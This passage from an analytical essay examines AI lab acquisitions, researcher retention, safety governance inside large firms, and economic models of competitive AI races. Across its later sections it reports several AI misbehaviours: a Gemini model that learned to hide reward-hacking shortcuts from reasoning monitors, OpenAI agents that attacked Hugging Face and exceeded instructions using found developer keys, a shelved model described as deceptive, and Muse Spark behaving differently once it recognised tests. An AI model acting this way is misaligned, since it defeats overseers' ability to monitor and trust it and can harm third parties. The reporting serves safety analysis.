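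The first two rows probably overstate the damage. Ornaghi and Cassi compared people who stopped patenting only with people who continued, although some of those who stopped would have done so without the acquisition. They also compared people who changed employers with people who kept their jobs, so the ordinary disruption of changing employers counts as an effect of the acquisition. Patent dates also cannot show whether someone left before or after the deal.

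The difference in output among the inventors who stayed matters more for AI labs. Those who worked with the buyer's staff filed about 11 percent fewer patents than their matches over the first three years, but had almost caught up after five. Those who worked apart from the buyer's staff lost more than half their output. Collaboration may not be the cause, because the collaborators had been more productive before the deal and buyers probably chose them for joint projects. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that a hired team does best when the buyer leaves it alone, as Nadella promised to do with OpenAI's staff, although DeepMind's early years inside Google suggest that it sometimes does.

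Drug companies also usually buy other firms for their products and patents. After Glaxo bought Wellcome in the 1990s, it closed Wellcome's main British research site, which had 1,500 scientists and other staff. A company that pays mainly for researchers has much less reason to close their lab, so losses after an AI acquihire should be smaller than these averages.

### How quickly acquired staff leave

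J. Daniel Kim, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, compared workers who joined a company when it bought their start-up with ordinary hires who had similar skills and experience. Within a year, 33 percent of the acquired workers and 12 percent of the ordinary hires had left, as Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*. The research covered 3,700 start-up acquisitions between 1990 and 2011 and about 230,000 acquired workers, according to Recruiting News Network.

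Kim's working paper, *Hiring through Startup Acquisitions*, attributes the difference to the fact that ordinary hires choose their employer, while most start-up employees have no say in whether their company is sold or who buys it. License-and-hire deals should reduce this problem, because each researcher can refuse the job and would forfeit stock by leaving early. Even so, most of Adept's co-founders had left Amazon after about a year, and some of the people Meta hired individually in 2025 left within weeks.

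People who leave after an acquisition may still contribute to the field. Kim (2022), in *Startup acquisitions, relocation, and employee entrepreneurship*, found that acquisitions made employees considerably more likely to found new companies, both in their old industry and outside it, possibly because the new owner does not prioritize their ideas. An acquisition can therefore slow the buyer down and also create new competitors.

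The most widely quoted retention figures for AI labs come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. It invests in start-ups, so it has a commercial interest in how attractive they look as employers. It estimates retention from its own database of professional profiles, without access to the companies' staff records. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the same company two years later.

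| Company | Still there after two years | Implied average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

*SignalFire's 2025 retention figures, with the yearly loss calculated from them.*

Working for an incumbent does not explain this order, because DeepMind, which Google owns, kept nearly as many people as Anthropic and more than OpenAI. Google's restrictions on joining competitors may have helped DeepMind keep them. The figures also predate Meta's 2025 campaign and DeepMind's losses in 2026. The Meta figure may include many employees who don't work on AI. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) left Meta's AI staff out of its analysis of frontier labs because LinkedIn does not list them separately from Meta's other employees.

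SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that Anthropic was winning the contest for talent, but the ratios also depend on lab size, because a larger lab has more people who can leave. If DeepMind had five times Anthropic's staff and everyone was equally likely to switch, five people would move to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way. SignalFire acknowledged that DeepMind's size and long-serving staff explained some of the difference, but still considered the scale of the movement striking.

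### Hiring people to keep them from a rival

Incumbents might also hire researchers they cannot use well, just to keep them from a competitor. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, call this talent hoarding. In their model, two large firms compete with each other, and a start-up works in an unrelated market, so buying it removes no competitor. Each firm knows how well the start-up's staff would suit it, but not how well they would suit its rival. One firm can bid first.

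Suppose two rival firms each earn 100 and a start-up earns 20. If one firm buys the start-up for 20 but is a poor match for its staff, it earns 110 before subtracting the purchase price and 90 after. But if the rival buys the start-up and is a good match, the first firm's profit falls from 100 to 70. Buying at a loss is therefore worthwhile for the first firm if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival is a good match. The firm does use its new staff, but for work that suits them less well, so they are less productive than they would have been at the start-up or the rival.

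A company that buys technology to keep it from a rival can later license it to that rival if both would profit. It cannot do the same with employees, so hoarding people is more wasteful than hoarding technology. Benkert and colleagues find hoarding most likely when there are few competitors, especially when a dominant firm faces a challenger, and when one buyer discovers the start-up before the others do. It is less likely when many firms compete, when they bid at the same time, or when the start-up can bargain hard.

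Leading AI researchers are well known and usually have several offers, so most of these conditions suggest little hoarding. But the motive to hoard does exist, and it was part of Nadella's reason for making OpenAI's staff an offer. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) argue in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* that defensive hiring does the most harm when the supply of researchers cannot easily grow. That is true of people who have trained frontier models. But they also assume that incumbents can underpay researchers because they face little competition for them, which hardly describes the market in which Meta recruited in 2025.

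Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian looked for direct evidence of hoarding in software firms after a US Supreme Court ruling weakened their patent protection. According to Choo, the affected firms' monthly net hiring rose by 0.31 percentage points, mostly because fewer people left. Wu and Qian suggest that firms with weaker patents held on to researchers to keep them from competitors. Truth on the Market's *Gotta Catch 'Em All?* objects that the data show only that firms kept more skilled staff, which good management could explain just as well. The hiring figures and the patent ruling can't show whether the researchers had useful work to do.

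### How much of this applies to frontier AI

Patents are a poor measure of AI progress. Labs keep many of their best methods secret, and an engineer who makes a training run twice as efficient may never appear on a patent. A researcher who patents less after a move may have become less productive, or the new employer may just prefer secrecy or have assigned the researcher to a product. Patent citations also accumulate far too slowly to track AI progress.

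The replacement effect also requires an existing profit to protect. If the incumbent in the first example earned nothing from its current product, it would make 80 from the idea, as much as the start-up, and would develop it. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were behind the frontier when they hired their teams and had little profit from their own frontier models to lose, so they had good reason to use whatever the new staff knew. Google's delay in releasing chatbots, however, may be an example of the effect.

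A firm gains nothing from holding back an idea that someone else will introduce anyway, even if it has a large existing business to protect. Akcigit and Goldschlag's model has only one inventor and one possible newcomer in each market, so hiring the inventor removes the threat of a new competitor. In frontier AI, several labs often pursue similar ideas at once. Once OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Google could no longer protect its search business by withholding its own chatbot.

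The cost of compute also changes the comparison. In the model, a start-up can always pay to develop its idea, but Adept and Character.AI both said that large models had become too expensive for them. If a start-up cannot raise the money, its idea may go unused unless an incumbent hires the team. Akcigit and Goldschlag ask how much a lack of funding affects where inventors choose to work. For AI teams that need thousands of chips, a lack of funding could outweigh the whole difference the two researchers measured.

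Having more colleagues may also make inventors more productive. Jin, Kermani and colleagues (2026) found that a 10 percent increase in the number of inventors at a firm raised each inventor's citation-weighted patent output by 2.2 percent. If this held for much larger increases, doubling a research staff would make each member about 17 percent more productive. This is far more optimistic than the research formula used earlier, which has diminishing returns. Perhaps the estimates differ because firms that hire more inventors also buy them more equipment. Jin and colleagues also found lower output per inventor at firms with more employees who were not inventors, which may be a disadvantage for a company the size of Google. The leading independent labs may be losing their advantage here, since SignalFire's 2026 report found that frontier labs employ proportionally more recruiters, finance staff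 and lawyers than the large technology companies do.

A rough calculation can estimate how much output an AI team loses when an incumbent acquires it. If Kim's averages apply, 67 of every 100 researchers remain after a year, compared with 88 if they had left at the rate of ordinary hires. With labour exponents of 0.25 and 0.55, the smaller team produces 7 to 14 percent less. If each remaining person also produces 4 to 11 percent less, as the inventor data suggest, the total loss is about 10 to 23 percent. With the corresponding compute exponents of 0.5 and 0.45, respectively, the team would need 24 to 81 percent more chips to make up for it.

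This range is more likely too high than too low for a license-and-hire deal, because researchers can refuse to move. The two losses may also overlap, since Akcigit and Goldschlag kept tracking inventors who changed jobs again. A start-up team that doubles its usable compute should therefore still speed up, while a team from a well-supplied lab could easily slow down. The studies give little reason to expect that joining an incumbent would halve a team's output, since the only people who stayed and lost that much were pharmaceutical inventors who did not work with the buyer's staff.

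## Whether safety research and a lab's mission survive inside a large firm

Patents and release dates measure how much a team produces, but not whether it still pursues its original purpose. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all set out to make advanced AI safe as well as powerful. Moving such a lab into an incumbent could have any of three effects, separately or together. The lab could lose a governing body that can put the mission before profit, its safety researchers could lose the time and compute that managers had set aside for them, and its staff could find it harder to object to a decision without risking their jobs.

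Those who trust incumbents reply that a company with a large existing business has more to lose from a scandal, as Google learned from its Bard advertisement. Its shareholders may therefore want caution. Its profits can pay for safety researchers and their chips in years when a start-up would be cutting costs. It also has lawyers, security engineers and review procedures that a young lab would have to hire or set up.

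These advantages are real, but they mainly protect the company. Shareholders lose money when a product embarrasses the firm, whereas other people would suffer most of the harm from an AI catastrophe. A rich firm can afford safety research, but its wealth doesn't oblige it to do any.

### DeepMind's attempts to keep some independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent misuse of the lab's technology. The public learned of the agreement only through a leak. Three years later, according to a Guardian article carried by the Oxford Martin School, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. The board may have given good advice, but outsiders could not tell whether it had ever overruled anyone.

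DeepMind's managers also spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofit groups. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google replied that independence made little sense after it had put so much money into the lab. It ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

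Hassabis told DeepMind's staff that a board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review their work, according to Fudzilla (2021). Its members included Mustafa Suleyman, who had moved from DeepMind to Google. Such a board can catch a careless project, but most of its members work for Google, and DeepMind's mission might require them to sacrifice Google's profits.

Google's ownership of DeepMind can explain this decision, which came 19 months before ChatGPT appeared and so was not a response to the race that followed. Once DeepMind had sold itself and come to depend on Google's money, it had little to bargain with. For lasting protection, its founders needed to write the board's powers into the terms of the sale. Satya Nadella's 2023 promise that OpenAI's staff would keep their own identity and culture inside Microsoft had the same weakness, since he offered them no governing body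 of their own. DeepMind's independence kept shrinking after the talks failed, and The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) describes the August 2026 reorganisation as a further erosion.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI for drone surveillance. Google withdrew from it and published AI principles that ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. On 4 February 2025, it removed those limits. The deleted passage had the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", according to Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Google answered their questions with a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. In a letter to Sundar Pichai published by Senator Markey's office (2025), US senators objected that Google seemed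 to have reversed a key promise.

A Google worker described a widespread feeling among employees that the company should not be in the "business of war", according to Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies*. In Common Dreams' *'Corporate War Machine'*, a former member of Google's ethical AI staff predicted that the company would now probably work on technology that can kill people directly. Both outlets campaign on such issues, and two people are too few to represent a workforce of Google's size.

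The results of each protest are better evidence about the culture. The 2018 protest changed Google's policy. In 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, Time reported that August. Several more resigned over the April 2026 military contract. Neither protest has visibly changed anything. Staff can still object, but Google seems to give their objections less weight than it did in 2018.

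Independent labs have also reversed bans on military use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI did so between 2024 and 2026, as did Google DeepMind and Meta. An incumbent owner therefore cannot be the main reason for the shift. Anthropic did refuse the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. But the Index's reviewers criticised its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school that killed many civilians.

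### What Google published about Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026, Google released a safety report of more than 90 pages with its model Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of human control, with separate sections on tests by outside organisations. Google reports that AI had automated some parts of its AI research but had not significantly accelerated that research as a whole.

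Safety researchers read a reasoning model's written thoughts for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that in one small training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect this written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of cheating then rose by 26 percent during training, while words associated with cheating fell by 61 percent. The model did not mention 11.2 percent of its shortcuts at the start and 36.4 percent at the end. These figures suggest that the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose to about four times its starting level. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model continued to mention its shortcuts about as often.

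This safety research is useful because it warns other labs that they can unintentionally train a model to hide its cheating. A firm that cared only about its reputation would have had good reason to withhold the result. So DeepMind's safety research has survived almost thirteen years inside Google, even though the governing body its founders wanted has not. The lack of that body would matter if a test found something alarming. The Index's reviewers could not tell which body at Google, if any, could halt a release over its executives' objections.

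### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI was not owned by a large incumbent, but it did not keep its best-known promise to safety researchers. In July 2023, it set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received the promised compute and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

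Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI throughout, but this formal independence did not protect the team's compute. OpenAI's own managers decided how to divide its chips, though one could still blame an incumbent, since OpenAI rented those chips from Microsoft and needed income to justify Microsoft's investment. Safety researchers who joined Google or Microsoft would have faced the same competition for chips, and probably the same disappointment unless they had their share in writing.

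### Anthropic's founders and its trust

An earlier group of OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned at the end of 2020 and started the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Press accounts often attribute the split to Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI. Amodei denied this in a 2024 podcast interview and said it was more productive to pursue his own vision than to argue with someone else's. Either way, people who cared about safety were able to leave and raise money for a new lab. That would be harder now that a frontier model costs so much more to train.

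The founders tried to protect Anthropic's mission with a Long-Term Benefit Trust. After the company filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 percent of the vote. Public shareholders will have almost no control, so they could not force Anthropic to sell itself to an incumbent or to release a model early.

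Anthropic's trust is stronger than any protection DeepMind obtained, but it has limits. The arrangement gives the founders a great deal of power, and shareholders and directors can amend the trust's terms. The trust also cannot stop staff from leaving. OpenAI's board had full authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it lost the dispute because most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Anthropic's trustees could face a similar threat if they dismissed a popular chief executive and an incumbent was ready to hire everyone.

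The trust also has not prevented Anthropic from weakening its commitments. The company once pledged to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. Cheng also noticed that the company's public safety roadmap contained no goal for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

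By 2026, OpenAI was taking precautions that delayed its own research. In July, its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped some of its research and moved the rest to more secure computers. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One of those models, Astra, also appeared capable enough at hacking to reach the company's highest danger level.

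A second halt followed in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case they used developer keys they had found to gather public data from the Department of Education. In another they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Condon put the decision to halt on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed these incidents, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Training and evaluation of the company's most capable models therefore stopped for between six and eleven days.

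During that halt, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. On the same day, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it.

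OpenAI lost a product launch and weeks of work on its best models because of these decisions. But it made them after public embarrassments and under pressure from lawmakers, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting commitment than an unprompted pause would be. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause and said its safeguards already prevented such behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

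### How six companies compare

The six main companies in this debate (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic) have all published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they'll do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all six among the nine developers whose policies contain explicit danger thresholds. The frameworks differ more in who can enforce them. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders may reject under a board committee's oversight. The Index's reviewers found that Meta gives its board no power over releases.

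For the Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (independent) | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI (independent) | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
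| Google DeepMind (incumbent) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Meta (incumbent) | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ | F |

*Selected grades from the July 2026 AI Safety Index, where 4.0 is an A. The experts did not grade Microsoft or Amazon.*

The grades rely mostly on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive firm would score badly. The evidence also ends on 3 June, before OpenAI's pauses and the report on Gemini 4 Argon. Still, the independent labs' lead is clearest in governance. In risk assessment, Google DeepMind received the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI.

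Outside evaluators have recently gained much more access at the independent labs. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements that place assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire inside the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Google and Meta also use outside testers but have not announced anything comparable. Giving evaluators access does not show that a lab is safe, and METR wrote in October that Anthropic's risk report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

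Meta's experience shows how hard it can be to interpret an outside safety test. Apollo Research, which checks AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined Muse Spark before its release. Meta wrote in its launch post that Muse Spark recognised more often than any other model Apollo had studied that it was being tested, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because of this. Good results in such a test are weaker evidence of how the model will behave with real users. To its credit, Meta published the finding, but it did not consider it a reason to delay the release.

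### Ownership, leadership and competitive pressure

Ownership doesn't seem to decide how seriously a company takes safety, since neither the incumbents nor the independent labs score alike in the Index. Google DeepMind's score is closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's, and OpenAI's is closer to Google DeepMind's than to Anthropic's. The three incumbents among the nine companies (Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud) average 1.40, and the other six average 1.21. The order reverses if Elon Musk's xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX bought early in 2026, is counted as an incumbent. The incumbents then average 1.21 and the independents 1.32.

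Leadership accounts for some of the remaining spread in scores. Anthropic's founders cared enough about safety to start a company over it, while the leaders of Mistral, the French lab with the lowest score, consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. But a leader's stated concern is a poor predictor of how their lab treats safety. Musk helped found OpenAI because he feared Google's control of AI, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his own lab, xAI. Altman ran OpenAI both when it kept the Superalignment team short of chips and when it halted its most advanced training. By 2026, the models had become more dangerous and more people were watching.

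Competition best explains why AI companies weaken their safety pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems approached specified dangers. Some of the new wording lets a company relax its rules if a competitor does not follow similar ones. Two of the four are independent labs and two belong to incumbents, so ownership made little difference here.

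Regulation also narrows the gap between the two kinds of company. OpenAI wrote its public governance rules partly to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice, which cover large developers regardless of who owns them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to models the company has released, and only in some cases to those it uses internally. The reviewers found the same weak coverage of internal models across the industry. OpenAI disclosed that many of its own staff were already using the model before outsiders finished testing it.

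Ownership does seem to affect who makes the final decisions. No lab inside an incumbent has a body like Anthropic's trust, though DeepMind tried for years to get one. A team that moves to an incumbent can expect to keep its safety research if its new managers value it, but not to keep a veto.

### Why weaker safety work need not bring faster progress

The four companies in the table rank in the same order in the Index as their best models did on Artificial Analysis's index in November, which suggests that neglecting safety does not always speed up a lab. Meta, for example, has evidently not gained a lead by scoring lower on safety. The matching order does not show that safety work makes a lab faster, because rich labs can afford both safety work and rapid development, and labs with the most capable models have the most to test.

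Taking chips back from safety research may also speed up a lab's other research less than one might expect. If a lab reserves a fifth of its research compute for safety and then takes it all back, its other research speeds up by 11 to 12 percent, assuming a compute exponent of 0.45 to 0.5 in the research formula. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team less than that, because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023. Once OpenAI's total compute had grown fivefold, the same chips would have been 4 percent of it, and taking them back would have sped up other research by about 2 percent.

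A lab has to weigh this saving against the losses from accidents. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest but not every run in which a model could use tools. It now monitors far more, which takes about 20 percent as much computation as the work being monitored. If OpenAI monitored half of its research compute this way, the formula implies that it would lose 15 to 17 days of progress a year. Monitoring all of it would lose 29 to 32 days. The two pauses in 2026 lasted 20 to 25 days in all, and OpenAI's largest run stayed on hold for longer. Monitoring everything from the start might therefore have lost about as much time as it saved, and might not have prevented the attack. But monitoring less did not make OpenAI clearly faster, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

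Safety research can also improve the product directly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike and Dario Amodei, published a method for training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, because they wanted AI to pursue goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which sped up the industry more than most work intended to do so. A model that cheats on its tasks or exceeds its instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did, is less useful as well as more dangerous. An incumbent that moved its safety researchers to product work might therefore slow the product down.

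## How the number of competing labs affects the pace of the whole field

When an incumbent absorbs a lab, the effect on the field depends on how productive the combined team is and how the remaining labs react. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s with models of patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and only the first to finish is rewarded.

### Patent races and a worked merger

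In the simplest model, a lab is equally likely to succeed at any moment, however long it has been trying. If its success rate is h per year, a lab working alone takes 1/h years on average. The rates of independent labs add up, so with n equal labs the average wait for the first success is

1 / (nh).

Four labs that each succeed at a rate of 0.1 per year would take ten years on average alone, but the first of them succeeds after 2.5 years on average. Suppose two of the four merge. If the merged lab has a rate of 0.15, the total rate falls from 0.4 to 0.35 and the average wait grows to 2.9 years. If pooled chips and ideas raise its rate to 0.25, the wait shrinks to 2.2 years. The merged lab needs a rate of at least 0.2, twice that of either original lab, to avoid slowing the field down. The formula exaggerates the loss if the two labs were duplicating each other's work.

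The remaining labs may also change how much they spend. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for its research in advance. If the prize is worth V, the firm spends x, its rivals' combined success rate is a and the interest rate is r, its expected profit is

Vh / (a + h + r) − x.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had each firm pay x every year until somebody wins, plus a fixed cost F at the start:

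(Vh − x) / (a + h + r) − F.

Firms respond to competition in opposite ways depending on whether they pay for research up front or for as long as the race lasts. In Loury's model, firms pay up front, so an extra rival lowers a firm's chance of winning without lowering its costs, and each firm spends less. The invention still arrives sooner, because the newcomer's effort outweighs the others' cuts. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms keep paying until one of them wins. An extra rival shortens the time a firm expects to pay and makes it riskier to hold back, so each firm spends more.

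The table applies both models to the merger. It assumes that a lab's success rate rises with the square root of its spending, that interest is zero and that the merged lab's success rate is fixed.

| Merged lab's success rate | Rivals don't react | Rivals pay in advance (Loury) | Rivals pay as they go (Lee and Wilde) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.86 years | 2.78 years | 2.90 years |
| 0.25 | 2.22 years | 2.27 years | 2.20 years |

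*Illustrative average wait for the first success after two of four labs merge.*

After a disappointing merger, the other two labs face weaker competition. In Loury's model, where labs commit their spending up front, they respond by spending more, which makes up some of the lost time. In Lee and Wilde's, where labs spend over time, they spend less, which adds to the delay. A successful merger has the opposite effects. Frontier labs have both kinds of cost, since they sign chip contracts years ahead but pay salaries as they go. In this example, though, the other labs' reactions change the wait by a month at most, and the merged lab's own productivity matters far more. Both of the other labs would have to raise their success rates by a quarter to cancel out the disappointing merger.

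Frontier AI differs from a patent race because labs compete over a series of models, several labs can earn money from similar products at once, and a lab close to an advance is more likely to succeed soon than one that has just begun. The fastest race is also not necessarily the best one. Loury found that free entry can attract more firms than is good for society if small research efforts are inefficient, because each newcomer ignores how much it lowers the others' chances.

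### Why moderate competition can produce the most innovation

In a 2005 paper, Philippe Aghion and four other economists studied British industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by profit margins, and innovation by US patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation was highest in industries with moderate competition.

One explanation is that the effect of competition on innovation depends on whether rivals are equally advanced. Suppose two equally advanced firms earn 40 each when competition is gentle and 10 each when it is fierce, while a firm that pulls ahead earns 100 either way. Fierce competition raises the gain from pulling ahead from 60 to 90. But a firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing would gain only 10 by catching up, compared with 40 under gentle competition, so it may give up.

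When competition is weak, firms have little reason to pull ahead and tend to stay level, so slightly more competition makes most of them try harder. When competition is already fierce, some firms quickly pull ahead, leaving many industries with a leader and a discouraged follower, so more competition slows innovation overall.

The three leading AI labs were within four points of each other in November 2026. On this theory, the pressure to escape close rivals was probably making them go faster, and a merger between two of them would have reduced that pressure. Inflection and Adept look more like discouraged followers, so the pressure on the leaders probably changed little when incumbents hired those two companies' staff.

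The theory fits AI only loosely. Aghion and his colleagues assumed that a follower must match the leader before overtaking it, and that a leader gains nothing by extending its lead. AI labs often overtake without matching the leader first, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept improving their models while they led. Profit margins are also an imperfect guide to the number of labs, since two firms can compete more fiercely than ten. An incumbent may have less reason than an independent lab to pull ahead, because of the replacement effect.

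### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when teams can win by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

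A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which gives

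s = μ / (en),

or full safety if the result is above 1. Extra teams lower s because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own project riskier.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

*Probability of a disaster in the model when μ = 2 and e = 1.*

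In this example, going from four teams to three cuts the risk by 8 to 17 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. But they also found that extra teams make a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

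A merger in this model removes a team without strengthening any other, unlike a real merger. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If e is 1, the leader's capability is 1.5, and two followers have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the followers merge into a team with a capability of 1.3, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent even though there are fewer teams. Meta's hiring in 2025 was closer to this case, because it brought a trailing firm nearer to the leaders. A deal that strengthened the leader would have the opposite effect.

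Teams in the model also race to a single finish line and get no warnings along the way. But OpenAI had time to stop, change its safeguards and start again after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Caution also doesn't always slow a team down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, suggested that AI might need some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all.

Competition can also reward caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in portraying his company as a good influence, but the method requires several employers who want the same people. If one incumbent employed most of these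 people, they would have less bargaining power.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions.

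In the race model, keeping this promise would remove a team and increase the leader's advantage, so the leader could be more cautious. But it would also give the leader extra researchers, and possibly chips, when it was already close to the goal. With other labs still racing, AGI might then arrive sooner unless the leader chose to use its advantage to slow down.

The charter lets OpenAI decide which projects qualify and leaves the details to later agreements. The promise does not appear in the company's newer statement of principles, Altman's *Our principles* (2026), which says only that the company expects to work at times with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) read this as a sign that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website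 two months later, so the company had not openly withdrawn the promise.

A leading lab's promise to stop competing and join another would be hard to keep. Desmarais put Anthropic's value in April 2026 at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI's, and investors who had paid such prices would probably resist giving up the race. In his new principles, Altman also opposes letting a few companies control superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with two leading labs joining together.

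### The debate over a single project

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI, considers the extreme form of concentration, in which a single project does all Western work on AGI. It finds the effect on speed unclear, because pooling all the West's compute would speed up the work, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down.

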